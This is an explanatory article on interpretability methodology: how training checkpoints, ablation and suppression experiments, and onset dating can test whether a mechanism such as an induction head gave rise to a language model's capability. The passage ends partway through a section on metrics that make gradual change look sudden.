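# Using training checkpoints to test how a model's capabilities arose: what the order of events can and cannot establish

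## Training checkpoints and the claims made from them

A training checkpoint is a saved copy of a neural network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes, from one point in its training. Developers save checkpoints mainly so that they can resume a crashed run from the last good copy. Researchers also run the same tests on a series of checkpoints, from the random starting state to the finished model, to find out roughly when something first appeared. They use these dates to check explanations of how it came about. The usual explanation is that a mechanism (an identifiable part of the network, or a computation inside it) formed during training, and that a capability (something the model can do, measured by its behaviour on a task) came about as a result.

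This work belongs to interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs, and most of it concerns language models.

### How training changes a model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. During training, a program computes a loss that measures how badly the model predicted each token. The loss for one token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 when $p$ is one half and 4.6 when $p$ is one in a hundred. An untrained model spreads probability almost evenly over its vocabulary, so with 50,000 tokens its average loss starts near 10.8.

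Each training step runs a batch of text through the model, averages the loss, and computes the gradient, $g$, which measures how the loss would change if each weight rose a little. An optimiser then moves every weight a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version, the new weight is $w - \eta g$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the move. Nobody specifies a mechanism. A part of the network grows because, given all the other weights at that step, growing it reduced the loss. That part may still be there at step 100,000 even if the conditions that favoured it at step 5,000 are gone.

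The initial values of a model's weights and the order of its training text are both random. A seed is a number that determines such random choices. Two models trained with the same recipe but different seeds differ only by chance.

A checkpoint stores a model's weights after a given training step. Because the network's architecture stays the same during training, the weights are enough to run the model as it was at that step. Resuming training exactly also requires the optimiser's running averages and the position in the data. Researchers have to infer what happened between checkpoints, because it isn't saved.

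### Heads, circuits, probes and ablation

Nearly all of these models are transformers, which stack many similar layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the layers as reading from and writing to a shared channel called the residual stream. The stream holds a list of numbers at each token position, and every layer adds its output to those numbers. Ignoring some rescaling, the stream after the last layer is the representation of the input token plus the sum of everything the layers have written.

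Each layer has a feed-forward block, which transforms the numbers at each position separately, and attention heads, which move information between positions. In a language model of this kind, a head forms a query for each position, compares it with a key at that position and every earlier one, and turns the match scores into weights that add up to one. It then copies over a mixture of the information at those positions in proportion to the weights. When researchers say that a head "attends to" a token, they mean that the token has received a large weight. The smallest model in the Pythia collection described below has 48 heads, and the largest has 1,440.

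Several parts of a model often work together, and a circuit is one way to describe the mechanism. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation in which a set of components, and the connections that carry information between them, jointly contribute to some behaviour.

Researchers have two common ways to examine such parts. With a probe, they train a small classifier to read some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from the numbers inside the model. If the classifier succeeds, the information is there, but the model may not use it. With ablation, they remove or neutralise a part of the trained model and measure what changes in its behaviour. Ablation comes closer to showing that the part contributes to that behaviour, though a large drop in performance can have more than one explanation.

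### Induction heads and in-context learning

The most studied pairing of mechanism and capability involves the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. Given A B … A, it makes B more likely to come next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", after which induction heads favour "sat on the mat".

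This takes two heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token one place forward, so the position of B now records that the token before it was A. When A appears again, the second head, which is the induction head proper, uses that record to attend to B and raises the probability that B comes next. Because the second head depends on the first head's output, Olsson and colleagues had found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer ones.

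For larger models, where tracing the weights is hard, they define an induction head by what it does on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the score of that token (copying). Random tokens are a good test because facts memorised from the training text could not help predict them.

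The capability is in-context learning, which means doing better at a task by using examples or text in the prompt, with no change to the weights. Suppose a prompt reads "sea: mer, bread: pain, house:" and the model continues with "maison". The pairs were enough to indicate the task without an instruction to translate into French. Researchers call a prompt with examples like these a few-shot prompt, and they measure the gain by comparing accuracy with and without the examples.

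Olsson and colleagues instead measured in-context learning by taking the loss at the 500th token of a text and subtracting the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. A model with a loss of 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th scores −0.4, and a lower score means that the model gains more from the longer context. This measure does not depend on a choice of tasks, but it covers much more than few-shot learning. For example, a model can improve its score by predicting that a name from the first paragraph will come up again in the tenth. An explanation of how in-context learning arose may therefore hold for one measure and fail for the other. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, a claim that they called preliminary and that later findings have complicated.

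### Where the checkpoints come from

Companies seldom publish the intermediate states of their models, so this research relies on a few open collections. The best known is Pythia, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built for this kind of research. It has models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (weights). The team trained each size twice, once on a public collection of English text and once on a version with near-duplicates removed. They published 154 checkpoints for every model. One is the untrained network, ten are from steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and the remaining 143 are from every thousandth step until training ended at step 143,000. Each step covered about 2.1 million tokens, so from step 1,000 onwards consecutive checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart.

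Biderman and colleagues also fixed the order of the text. Within each of the two sets, every model read the same data in the same sequence, and the team published tools for reconstructing the exact contents of each batch. A researcher who sees something new in the checkpoint at step 20,000 can therefore look up what the model had read by then. The team gave an early example of a change that could not have been dated from the finished models. After about 65,000 steps, the models with 2.8 billion parameters or more began to do better on test items whose terms were frequent in the training text. This link was largely absent from smaller models.

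Pythia on its own has only one run per size and dataset, so a pattern found in it could come from the training recipe or from that particular run. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, had already addressed this problem for BERT, an older Google model that learns by filling in hidden words. They trained it 25 times with different seeds and published 28 checkpoints for each of five runs. Their comparison with the original BERT shows why one run is a poor basis for general claims. The original beat all 25 new models on a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, but did worse than they did on a reading-comprehension test. Sellam and colleagues thought that chance and small differences in the training setup could both have contributed.

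*PolyPythias* (2025) trained 45 additional Pythia models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes, and found the results largely stable from seed to seed, with some exceptions.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, has since published the checkpoints of much larger training runs. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, along with the training data and every intermediate checkpoint. The models were trained in several stages: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, a short stage on long documents, and then the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Ai2 labels each checkpoint by stage and step, as in "stage1-step10000" on the model card *Olmo 3 1025 7B*, and loading one takes one extra argument in the code. The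 first stage alone can run to more than 1.4 million steps. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) tested 21 checkpoints from that stage, mostly at doubling intervals and then close together towards the end. Studies commonly test only some of the available checkpoints, since each extra one takes computing time. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), a study of the order in which skills emerge, used about 20 checkpoints from each of nine models.

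Ai2 released the newest collection, Olmicro, on 30 November 2026 as a successor to Pythia. *Introducing Olmicro* describes five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with 1,707 checkpoints between them, mostly 1,000 steps apart. Ai2 built the collection because Pythia is dated. The largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, so its checkpoints can't show when the ability to do well on that test arises. Unlike Pythia, the Olmicro models use full attention in only a fifth of their layers. The other layers are recurrent, which means that they carry a running summary forward through the text, so an explanation based on attention heads in Pythia may need revision for Olmicro. The smallest model takes only about a day to train from scratch on a single eight-GPU machine, so a university group could train variants of it.

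### Why the finished model is not enough

Most interpretability researchers study models only at the end of training. Naomi Saphra, then a postdoctoral researcher at New York University, criticized this in *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), an essay in the online magazine The Gradient. She compared it to biology before Darwin. Europeans long believed that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was a gracious host, which seemed plausible as long as nobody asked how the arrangement had evolved. Saphra argued that interpretability researchers tell similar just-so stories when they find a tidy structure in a trained model and assume it must be there for a reason.

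Saphra lists other histories that could produce the same structure. It may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, which was once useful but no longer is. It may have been a precondition for something that developed later, as sensitivity to light had to come before the complex eye. It may compete with another structure for the same role, or be a side effect of training. The best-supported case involves neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. These neurons looked essential, but Saphra told Quanta Magazine in *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* that performance improved when researchers prevented them from forming during training.

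Saphra doubts that ablating the finished model can settle such questions. If switching off a neuron ruins a model's French, the neuron may be responsible for French, or it may interact so strongly with the rest of the network that removing it does many kinds of damage. In the essay she adds that these interventions put the network into states it never encountered in training, where erratic behaviour is unsurprising. As a modest remedy, she suggests running the same analysis on several intermediate checkpoints to see whether the explanation still makes sense.

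She had used checkpoints in her own work. She and her co-authors trained text classifiers repeatedly with different seeds and found that they fell into clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that each run had become trapped in its own region, but the weaker cluster could equally have contained slower runs that would have joined the better one in time. The final models alone could not distinguish these explanations. Checkpoints from earlier in training showed that models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it, while some others crossed over to the better one.

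Saphra acknowledges that observing training is not enough to support causal claims, which she says "require interventions." She compares this with antibiotic resistance, which biologists study by exposing bacteria to antibiotics instead of waiting for resistance to arise. Her caveat applies to some of her own examples, where she also argues from the course of training. For instance, she is more confident that language models handle sentences hierarchically because they learn short-range patterns first and learn longer ones more easily when these build on familiar short phrases. She also grants that some claims need no evidence from training history, such as the claim that a particular neuron is active when a particular property is present.

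Three years later, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argued more broadly, in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, that researchers should treat a model as a snapshot of a process and ask why it developed a behaviour, instead of the usual question, why it gave a certain output. They propose judging progress by three abilities, each harder than the one before: predicting a property before training ends, redirecting a run that is going wrong, and designing training that reliably produces what one wants. They respond to the objection that engineering already works well without such a theory by arguing that its fixes generalise poorly. They concede to those who put immediate safety measures first that stopgaps are often necessary.

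Biderman and colleagues make two points that bear directly on claims about how a capability arose. The first concerns what to count as a mechanism. They cite work on Pythia in which a model's overall method for a task stayed consistent across checkpoints and sizes, while the particular neurons involved kept changing. An explanation that names a type of attention head would therefore hold across checkpoints where one that names neuron 347 in layer 8 might not. The second is a warning that a curve fitted to past runs may predict a property without anyone knowing what causes it. Similarly, a mechanism that always appears shortly before a capability would be a useful early warning even if it contributed nothing to that capability.

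That possibility makes the dates hard to interpret. Suppose that in some run an induction head first passes its test at step 3,000, and accuracy on few-shot prompts starts to climb at step 5,000. The model may be using the head to answer those prompts. Or the head may have been needed while the skill was forming but play no part in it now. A third change may have produced both, one sooner than the other. The head may even have delayed the skill, so that accuracy would have started to climb earlier without it. All four histories give the same two dates, so the dates alone can't distinguish between them.

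## Stating an origin story as claims that can fail

The claim that a mechanism M gave rise to a capability C contains several claims: that M formed no later than C, that the model relies on M whenever it uses C, and that the model could not have acquired C without M. Any of these can be true while another is false, so a researcher has to state and test each one separately.

### Needing a mechanism to run and needing it to learn

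The finished model scores $C_T$ on a test of the capability. A researcher can ablate M in that model and measure the score again, which gives $C_T^{\text{abl}}$. A researcher can also train a new model from the same starting point while suppressing M so that it never forms, which gives $C_T^{\text{sup}}$. The capability needs M at run time if $C_T^{\text{abl}}$ is well below $C_T$, and it needed M in order to be learned if $C_T^{\text{sup}}$ is.

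These experiments answer different questions because they produce different models. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, pointed out that ablation only measures the effect of removing a neuron from a network that trained with it. It can't show whether the network had to develop that neuron.

Experiments on rats show that neurons can be necessary for learning a skill but not for performing it afterward. Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, taught rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for a drink of water. They silenced the neurons that connect the motor cortex to the striatum, a deep brain area involved in movement. When they did this before training, no rat mastered the task within 30,000 trials, while control rats needed about 18,600 on average. When they did it after training, performance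 did not change.

By contrast, when rats lost input from the thalamus, a relay area, after training, they lost the skill and could not relearn it, so both kinds of necessity held. Neither held for the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. Rats with damage there before training learned the task in about as many trials as controls.

The remaining combination is a mechanism that a capability needs at run time but did not need for learning. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in a small transformer with two layers of attention heads. The network saw two labeled images, then a third image from the same class as one of them, and had to give the matching label. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the network could only answer by looking back at the examples. It learned to do this with induction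 heads in the second layer. The researchers then trained the network again with all but one of the second-layer heads switched off from the start, and repeated this for each head. Every version reached near-perfect accuracy, though somewhat later than the full network, so no particular head was necessary for learning. But removing the one remaining head from any of these versions after training would presumably destroy the ability, since the second layer would have no other active head.

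The conclusion from this example also depends on what the researcher counts as M. If M is one particular head, the network can learn the task without it. If M is the whole class of second-layer induction heads, the experiment doesn't show whether the network could have learned the task without any of them.

### The roles a mechanism can play

A mechanism is a component in use if the capability relies on it when the model runs. It is a prerequisite if it had to form for the capability to be learned, whether or not the model still uses it. The same mechanism can be both, like the rats' thalamic input. A vestige is a mechanism that the capability no longer relies on but once did. It may have been a prerequisite, or the model may have been able to learn the capability without it.

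A by-product forms alongside the capability without contributing to it. Biologists call such traits spandrels, and Saphra's essay *The Parable of the Prinia’s Egg* gives the human chin and musicality as proposed examples. A competitor is a mechanism whose growth hinders the capability.

The best-studied vestiges are the neurons in image classifiers that favour a single class. Researchers call them class-selective and measure their selectivity with an index. If $\mu_{\max}$ is a neuron's average response to its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average response to all the others, the index is

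$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}.$$

A neuron that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to only a single class scores 1. A neuron with an average response of 3 to cats and 1 to every other class scores 0.5.

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) tracked this index in a 50-layer network as it learned to classify photographs. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images) and fell back over the next few. Ablating the most selective neurons did more damage in the early epochs than later. In the finished network, it did less damage than ablating neurons at random.

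The researchers then added a penalty to the loss to discourage selectivity. When the penalty was on from the start, accuracy was markedly worse throughout training. When it began at any point between epochs 1 and 5, the network did about as well as one without it. The selective neurons were therefore most important in the first epoch, and the selectivity that remained afterwards was no longer needed. Ranadive and colleagues could not explain why the network needed it so early. If they removed the penalty after the first few epochs, the network slowly recovered over 20 or more epochs. Early selectivity was therefore necessary for good accuracy on the normal training schedule, but perhaps not with longer training.

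This seems to contradict the example that Saphra gave Quanta Magazine, in which preventing such neurons from forming improved performance. Leavitt and Morcos had reported a similar result when they penalized class selectivity throughout the training of an 18-layer network and raised its test accuracy by more than 2%. In another network, trained on different images, they reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy. Taken alone, the first result would make class selectivity a competitor and the second would make it a by-product.

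The studies used different networks and images, and the penalty in the 2023 experiments was several times stronger than the range Leavitt and Morcos had found safe. Mild suppression may remove only selectivity the network doesn't need, while strong suppression may also remove selectivity it needs in the first epoch. A mechanism's role therefore depends on the training setup, and a claim about that role should include how much of the mechanism the researcher removed and when.

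A mechanism can also both help and hinder the same capability. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a small transformer on a similar image task, but each image class kept the same label throughout training. The network could therefore use in-context learning or a hybrid strategy. The hybrid relied on a memorised link between image and label but still needed the correct label to appear in the prompt. In-context learning emerged first, and the hybrid later replaced it.

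To test whether the hybrid blocked in-context learning, the researchers first trained a network on data that only the hybrid could solve, then switched it to data that allowed both strategies. In-context learning appeared for a while if they switched early, but never appeared if they switched after the hybrid had fully formed, as we would expect if the two strategies compete.

But a network that trained from scratch on data that only in-context learning could solve also struggled. It learned quickly when the researchers gave it a second layer taken from a network that had settled on the hybrid. The two strategies share their second layer but need the first layer to do different things, so the hybrid's second layer helped in-context learning while the strategies competed for the first layer. Because the hybrid as a whole is not just a competitor or just a prerequisite, a researcher has to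 divide M into parts small enough to have one role each.

The same network shows that a mechanism can persist while its function changes. Its second-layer induction heads remained after in-context learning had faded, but they supported the hybrid strategy instead. Finding induction heads in a finished model is therefore poor evidence that the model uses them for in-context learning.

### What each role predicts

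The table shows what to expect from each role. Roles that share a letter in a column are consistent with the same result, so that result can't distinguish between them.

| Role of M | Order of onsets | Ablating M in the finished model | Suppressing M throughout training |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use, and a prerequisite | M first (a) | C falls (b) | C does not appear (d) |
| In use, not a prerequisite | M first (a), or C first if M took over from another mechanism | C falls (b) | C appears, perhaps later (e) |
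| Prerequisite, no longer in use | M first (a) | No change (c) | C does not appear (d) |
| Vestige, not a prerequisite | M first (a), or C first if M took over from another mechanism | No change (c) | C appears, perhaps later (e) |
| By-product | Either order (a) | No change (c) | C appears on time (e) |
| Competitor | Either order (a) | No change (c), or C improves | C appears sooner or reaches a higher level |

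M can come first in every row, so observing that order does not distinguish between the roles. The ablation column distinguishes the two roles in which M is in use from the others. The suppression column distinguishes prerequisites from mechanisms the model did not need.

A by-product and a vestige that was not a prerequisite can give the same results in all three columns. Ablating M at an earlier checkpoint, when a vestige would still have been in use, can tell them apart. Singh and colleagues' first study contains a small example. In the finished network, they cut the direct route from the first-layer heads to the output but left intact what those heads supplied to the second layer. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points. The same cut at earlier checkpoints showed that the direct route had once helped the network to answer, so the route was a vestige even though the heads themselves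 were still in use.

Redundancy can make a component look unimportant even when the model uses it. In the finished network, ablating any head but the strongest had almost no effect, and ablating the strongest lowered accuracy by about 1%. But the strongest head alone, with the rest of its layer switched off, reached 98% accuracy, and the other heads together also reached 98%. A researcher who ablated one head at a time would have concluded that none of them did much.

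The opposite error is to mistake a vestige for a component in use. Saphra warns in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* that a vestige can be so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it does damage.

In the suppression column, "does not appear" always means "does not appear before training ends". The networks with a single second-layer head learned their task late, and some might not have learned it in a shorter training run. The researcher should fix the deadline and the passing score before running the experiment, to avoid deciding afterwards whether a delay counts as a failure.

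### The prinia's egg and the kinds of evidence

Saphra's essay takes its title from the tawny-flanked prinia, an African bird whose eggs have swirls and speckles that differ from one female to the next. European scientists assumed the markings were camouflage, but the naturalist Charles Swynnerton proposed that they worked like a watermark. The cuckoo finch lays its eggs in prinia nests, and a female who recognises her own pattern can tell which egg is the finch's.

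Saphra uses the case to classify evidence in two ways. The first is by how researchers get it. Observational evidence comes from watching, correlational evidence from natural variation across a population, and causal evidence from an intervention. The second is by whether it comes from the finished product, which she calls atemporal evidence, or from the product's development. The combinations for a mechanism M and a capability C in a neural network are as follows.

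| | Finished model | Across training |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | The model contains M and can do C | M forms, and C follows |
| Correlational | Among models with different seeds, those with more of M are better at C | Runs in which M forms earlier acquire C earlier |
| Causal | Ablating M lowers C | Suppressing M during training prevents C |

People based the camouflage theory on seeing patterned eggs in nests and thinking of a use for the pattern, without observing how it arose over time. Saphra considers this weak evidence, like the evidence behind just-so stories in interpretability research.

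Her evidence for the watermark theory fills three other cells. The atemporal correlational evidence is that the parasites' favourite hosts have more individual markings than other nesting birds. For developmental observation, Saphra compares continents, treating each as a checkpoint in the contest between parasite and host. Eggs are more elaborate in Africa and Australia, where brood parasites have a long history, than in Europe, where that history is shorter, or in North America, where, according to the essay, no birds depend entirely on other species' nests.

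That comparison is loose because checkpoints come from one training run, while the continents have different birds, predators and climates. The continents are more like several models trained for different lengths of time on different data.

The developmental causal evidence is stronger. When a host species spreads to an island without brood parasites, it loses its intricate markings over generations. This is a natural experiment, so the parasites' absence may not be the only relevant change. The island may also lack the mainland's predators, for example. With a neural network, a researcher can run a cleaner experiment by repeating a training run with the same data and starting weights and changing one thing.

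Saphra gives no bird example for the other two cells. In an atemporal causal test, researchers might repaint an egg and see whether the female still accepts it. In a developmental correlational test, they might compare many separate populations to see whether those that encountered the parasite earlier also developed elaborate markings earlier.

For neural networks, the correlational cells are easy to fill because new seeds supply random variation. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that if a structure and a behaviour vary together across many seeds, with everything else held fixed, they are probably linked. The link may still come from a third factor, such as some seeds learning everything faster. A missing correlation is also weak evidence against a link if all the seeds produced nearly the same amount of the structure. Saphra wrote the essay to introduce a study of attention heads that follow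 grammatical relations. That study used several cells because no single one had settled the question.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a language model learns to write code. When a closing bracket is due, some of its attention heads look back to the matching opening bracket. These heads appear at training step 12,000, and the model begins to close nested brackets correctly at step 20,000. A researcher concludes that the heads drive the model's ability to close brackets.

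No result could count against the story in this form. If ablating the heads in the finished model has no effect, the researcher can reply that they drove the learning but other components have since taken over their function. If the ability also develops in a model without bracket heads, the researcher can say that another mechanism must have played the same role there. If the heads turn out to appear after the ability, the researcher can say that they drove its later improvement. Each reply may be true, but each relies on a different meaning of "drive".

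Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, show how to make an untestable claim testable. They begin with "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN [deep neural network] function". This cannot be tested because nobody can say what it would mean for the neurons not to be the foundation. Their next version predicts only that such neurons exist, which could be true even if the network did not use them.

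A better version predicts that ablating the neurons lowers accuracy. The strongest version predicts that the loss of accuracy will be proportional to how selective the neurons are, and will occur on images containing the feature in question. It also includes a rival explanation, that the network relies on patterns spread across many neurons, in which case removing those patterns would do more damage than ablating the selective neurons.

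Even this last version concerns only a trained network. Its experiments are all ablations, so they could not show that the network needed selective neurons to learn. An origin story needs at least one prediction about a model trained without the mechanism.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) adds a useful checklist. It argues that a claim precise enough to help fix a model needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects from interventions, and clear criteria for success and failure. For the bracket story, the unit can't be "head 5 in layer 9", since a different head may do the job in another run. A bracket head can instead be any head that, averaged over a set of test fragments, places at least half of its attention on the matching opening bracket. The capability is the share of 1,000 unseen code fragments that the model closes with the right bracket out of three types,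 and its onset is the first checkpoint where that share passes 60%. The story then becomes three claims:

1. In each of five training runs with different seeds, bracket heads appear no later than the capability.
2. In the finished models, ablating all the bracket heads together lowers accuracy by at least 20 percentage points more than ablating the same number of other heads from the same layers.
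3. Models that train with a penalty that prevents bracket heads from forming are still below 60% at step 100,000, when training ends. Models that train with an equally strong penalty on an unrelated attention pattern pass 60%.

Suppose that the heads come first in all five runs. The first claim holds, but every role in the table allows that order. Suppose also that the finished models average 94% accuracy, and that ablating the bracket heads lowers this to 91% while ablating the other heads lowers it to 92%. Ablating the bracket heads lowers accuracy by just one point more, so the second claim fails. Before concluding that the heads are not in use, the researcher should check for redundancy, for example by also ablating heads that narrowly missed the definition. If accuracy still stays high, M is a prerequisite no longer in use, a vestige, a by-product or a competitor.

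The training experiment distinguishes between most of these claims. If the models without bracket heads finish at 41% and the controls at 93%, the third claim holds. The heads were a prerequisite for learning the ability, but the finished model no longer uses them, so the statement that they drive the ability was true only during training. If the models without bracket heads had instead passed 60% at step 9,000 and the controls only at step 20,000, the heads would have been competitors.

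If both groups had passed at about step 20,000, the heads would have been by-products or vestiges, and the researcher could not tell which from the finished models. They would have to ablate the heads at checkpoints from soon after step 20,000. A drop in accuracy at those checkpoints would mean that the model had once used these heads to close brackets and later stopped using them.

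## Choosing checkpoints and dating each change

The first claim in the bracket story was that the heads appear no later than the ability. Testing a claim like that requires dating both changes. The dates depend on which checkpoints the researcher tests, how they measure M and C, and what score they require to count each as present.

### Onset intervals

The onset of M is the point in training at which its score first reaches a stated threshold. This point nearly always falls between two checkpoints, so a researcher can only give an onset interval, the gap between the last checkpoint where the score is below the threshold and the first where it reaches it. If M is below the threshold at step 1,000 and reaches it at step 2,000, its onset interval is (1000, 2000], meaning after step 1,000 and no later than step 2,000.

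We can conclude that M came before C only if M is present at a checkpoint where C is still absent. Suppose the Pythia checkpoints place the onset of M in (1000, 2000] and the onset of C in (2000, 3000]. At step 2,000 the model has M but not C, so M came first. If both onsets fall in (1000, 2000], M may have formed at step 1,100 and C at step 1,900, or the reverse, and the published checkpoints can't show which. Reporting that they appeared together would also be wrong, because the onsets could be 800 steps apart, and the model trains on about 1.7 billion tokens in that many steps.

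In general, if the intervals are $(a_M, b_M]$ and $(a_C, b_C]$, M came first if $b_M \le a_C$. The delay between them is then more than $a_C - b_M$ steps and less than $b_C - a_M$. In the resolved example these limits are 0 and 2,000, so M may have led by anywhere from one step to almost 2,000.

An onset interval is easiest to interpret when the score stays above the threshold once it gets there, but scores can fall later. In *PolyPythias*, the set of Pythia models with ten seeds per size, accuracy on some tasks fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in every size but the largest. A noisy score can also cross the threshold several times. One solution is to count M as present only if it passes at three checkpoints in a row, provided the researcher adopts this rule before seeing the scores.

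### Choosing and checking the checkpoints

Several mechanisms form soon after step 1,000, just where Pythia's checkpoints become sparse. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that most Pythia models developed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens. Heads that copy a name into the answer emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, or roughly steps 1,000 to 4,000, a range with only four checkpoints.

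To save computing time, *PolyPythias* measured accuracy at steps 1,000 and 3,000 and then every 10,000 steps. That was enough to compare 50 runs, but an ability that appeared at step 4,000 would have an onset interval of (3000, 13000]. To establish an order, a researcher can start with a coarse set like this, then repeatedly halve the interval by testing published checkpoints inside it. If the score rises steadily, at most four more tests will narrow 10,000 steps to 1,000. The researcher has to test M and C at the same checkpoints for the rule to apply.

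If checkpoints every 1,000 steps are still too far apart, researchers can resume training from the last one before the change and save checkpoints more often. Unless they reproduce the original training exactly, though, this is a new run, and the change may happen at a different step.

Public checkpoints can also be mislabelled. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, computed a hash of every file, a short fingerprint that matches only when two files have the same contents. In one widely copied version of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, checkpoints with different step labels contained identical weights. A user had separately reported that the files were the same from step 0 to step 6,300. With those files, every score would stay flat until step 6,300 and then jump, so M and C would seem to appear together. The files load normally and have the right size, so ordinary checks miss the problem.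 Xun recommends comparing the hashes of all checkpoints before any analysis, and used a version of the model that passed this check.

### Thresholds can reverse the order

The table gives invented scores for a mechanism and a capability in one training run.

| Step | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

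With a threshold of 0.2, M's onset falls in (1000, 2000] and C's in (2000, 3000], so M comes first. With a threshold of 0.5, both onsets fall in (3000, 4000], so the order is unresolved. With a threshold of 0.58, C's onset falls in (3000, 4000] and M's in (4000, 5000], so C comes first.

The order changes because M rises early and levels off at 0.60, while C starts late and climbs to 0.95. The two scores may also not measure comparable things. M's could be the share of a head's attention that goes to the right token and C's the share of questions the model answers correctly, in which case half of one would not be equivalent to half of the other.

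One remedy is to measure each score as a fraction of its own total rise. M reaches its halfway point, 0.35, in (2000, 3000], and C reaches its halfway point, 0.50, in (3000, 4000]. M reaches every fraction either in an earlier interval than C or in the same one. But these dates depend on where the run ended, because a longer run might have raised M further and moved its halfway point.

Another remedy is to set each threshold just above the score of an untrained model or a set of unrelated heads, which dates the first detectable sign of each change. The ideal threshold for M would be the amount that C needs, but a researcher can learn that only by intervening. Researchers who don't know this amount should report the order over a range of plausible thresholds. If the order changes within that range, the scores do not establish the order.

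### Dating the sharpest acceleration

A researcher can avoid thresholds by dating the point where a curve bends most sharply. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, define the break point of a score $f$ as

$$\text{break}(f, \Delta) = \arg\max_t \big( [f(t+\Delta) - f(t)] - [f(t) - f(t-\Delta)] \big).$$

The first bracket is how much the score rises in the $\Delta$ steps after $t$, and the second is how much it rose in the $\Delta$ steps before. The break point is the step $t$ where the difference is greatest. In the invented run, with $\Delta$ = 1,000, C rises by 0.05, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25 between successive checkpoints. The rise grows by 0.15 at step 2,000 and by 0.20 at step 3,000, then shrinks, so C's break is at step 3,000. M's rises are 0.15, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, which grow only at step 2,000, so M's break is at step 2,000.

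Chen and colleagues applied the formula to BERT models trained with three seeds. The mechanism was a group of attention heads that follow grammatical relations, measured by how well the attention weights recovered a sentence's grammatical structure. The capability was choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair. Both breaks came during a steep fall in the loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, and the mechanism's came first. They call these dates the structure onset and the capabilities onset, although each marks the start of a climb and not a threshold crossing. They then suppressed the heads during training to test whether the capability depended on them.

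Break points have drawbacks too. The formula returns a date even for a curve with no real bend, and only one date for a curve with several bends. For a score that improves by falling, such as the loss, the researcher must reverse the sign to find where the improvement begins. The formula also magnifies noise, because it adds two scores and subtracts a third twice. If the errors in the scores are independent and each has standard deviation $\sigma$, the result's error has standard deviation $\sqrt{1+1+4}\,\sigma$, or about $2.4\sigma$.

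The result also depends on $\Delta$. With $\Delta$ = 2,000, step 3,000 is the only step in the invented run with scores 2,000 steps before and after it, so M and C tie. Where a checkpoint is missing, Chen and colleagues estimate its score from the others, but an estimate can't recover a bend between the scored checkpoints.

### Metrics that make gradual change look sudden

How a researcher scores a capability can change the date they assign to it by thousands of training steps. Suppose a task has five-token answers and the model gets credit only if every token is right. If it gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^5$. In the invented run below, $p$ rises steadily.

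| Step | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that each token is right | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Probability that the whole answer is right | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Average number of wrong tokens | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

If M's score rises exactly as $p$ does, a researcher who sets thresholds of 0.6 for M and 0.5 for whole answers would date M to (1000, 2000] and C to (4000, 5000]. M would seem to precede C by at least 2,000 steps, even though the model improved at the task at the same rate as M grew.

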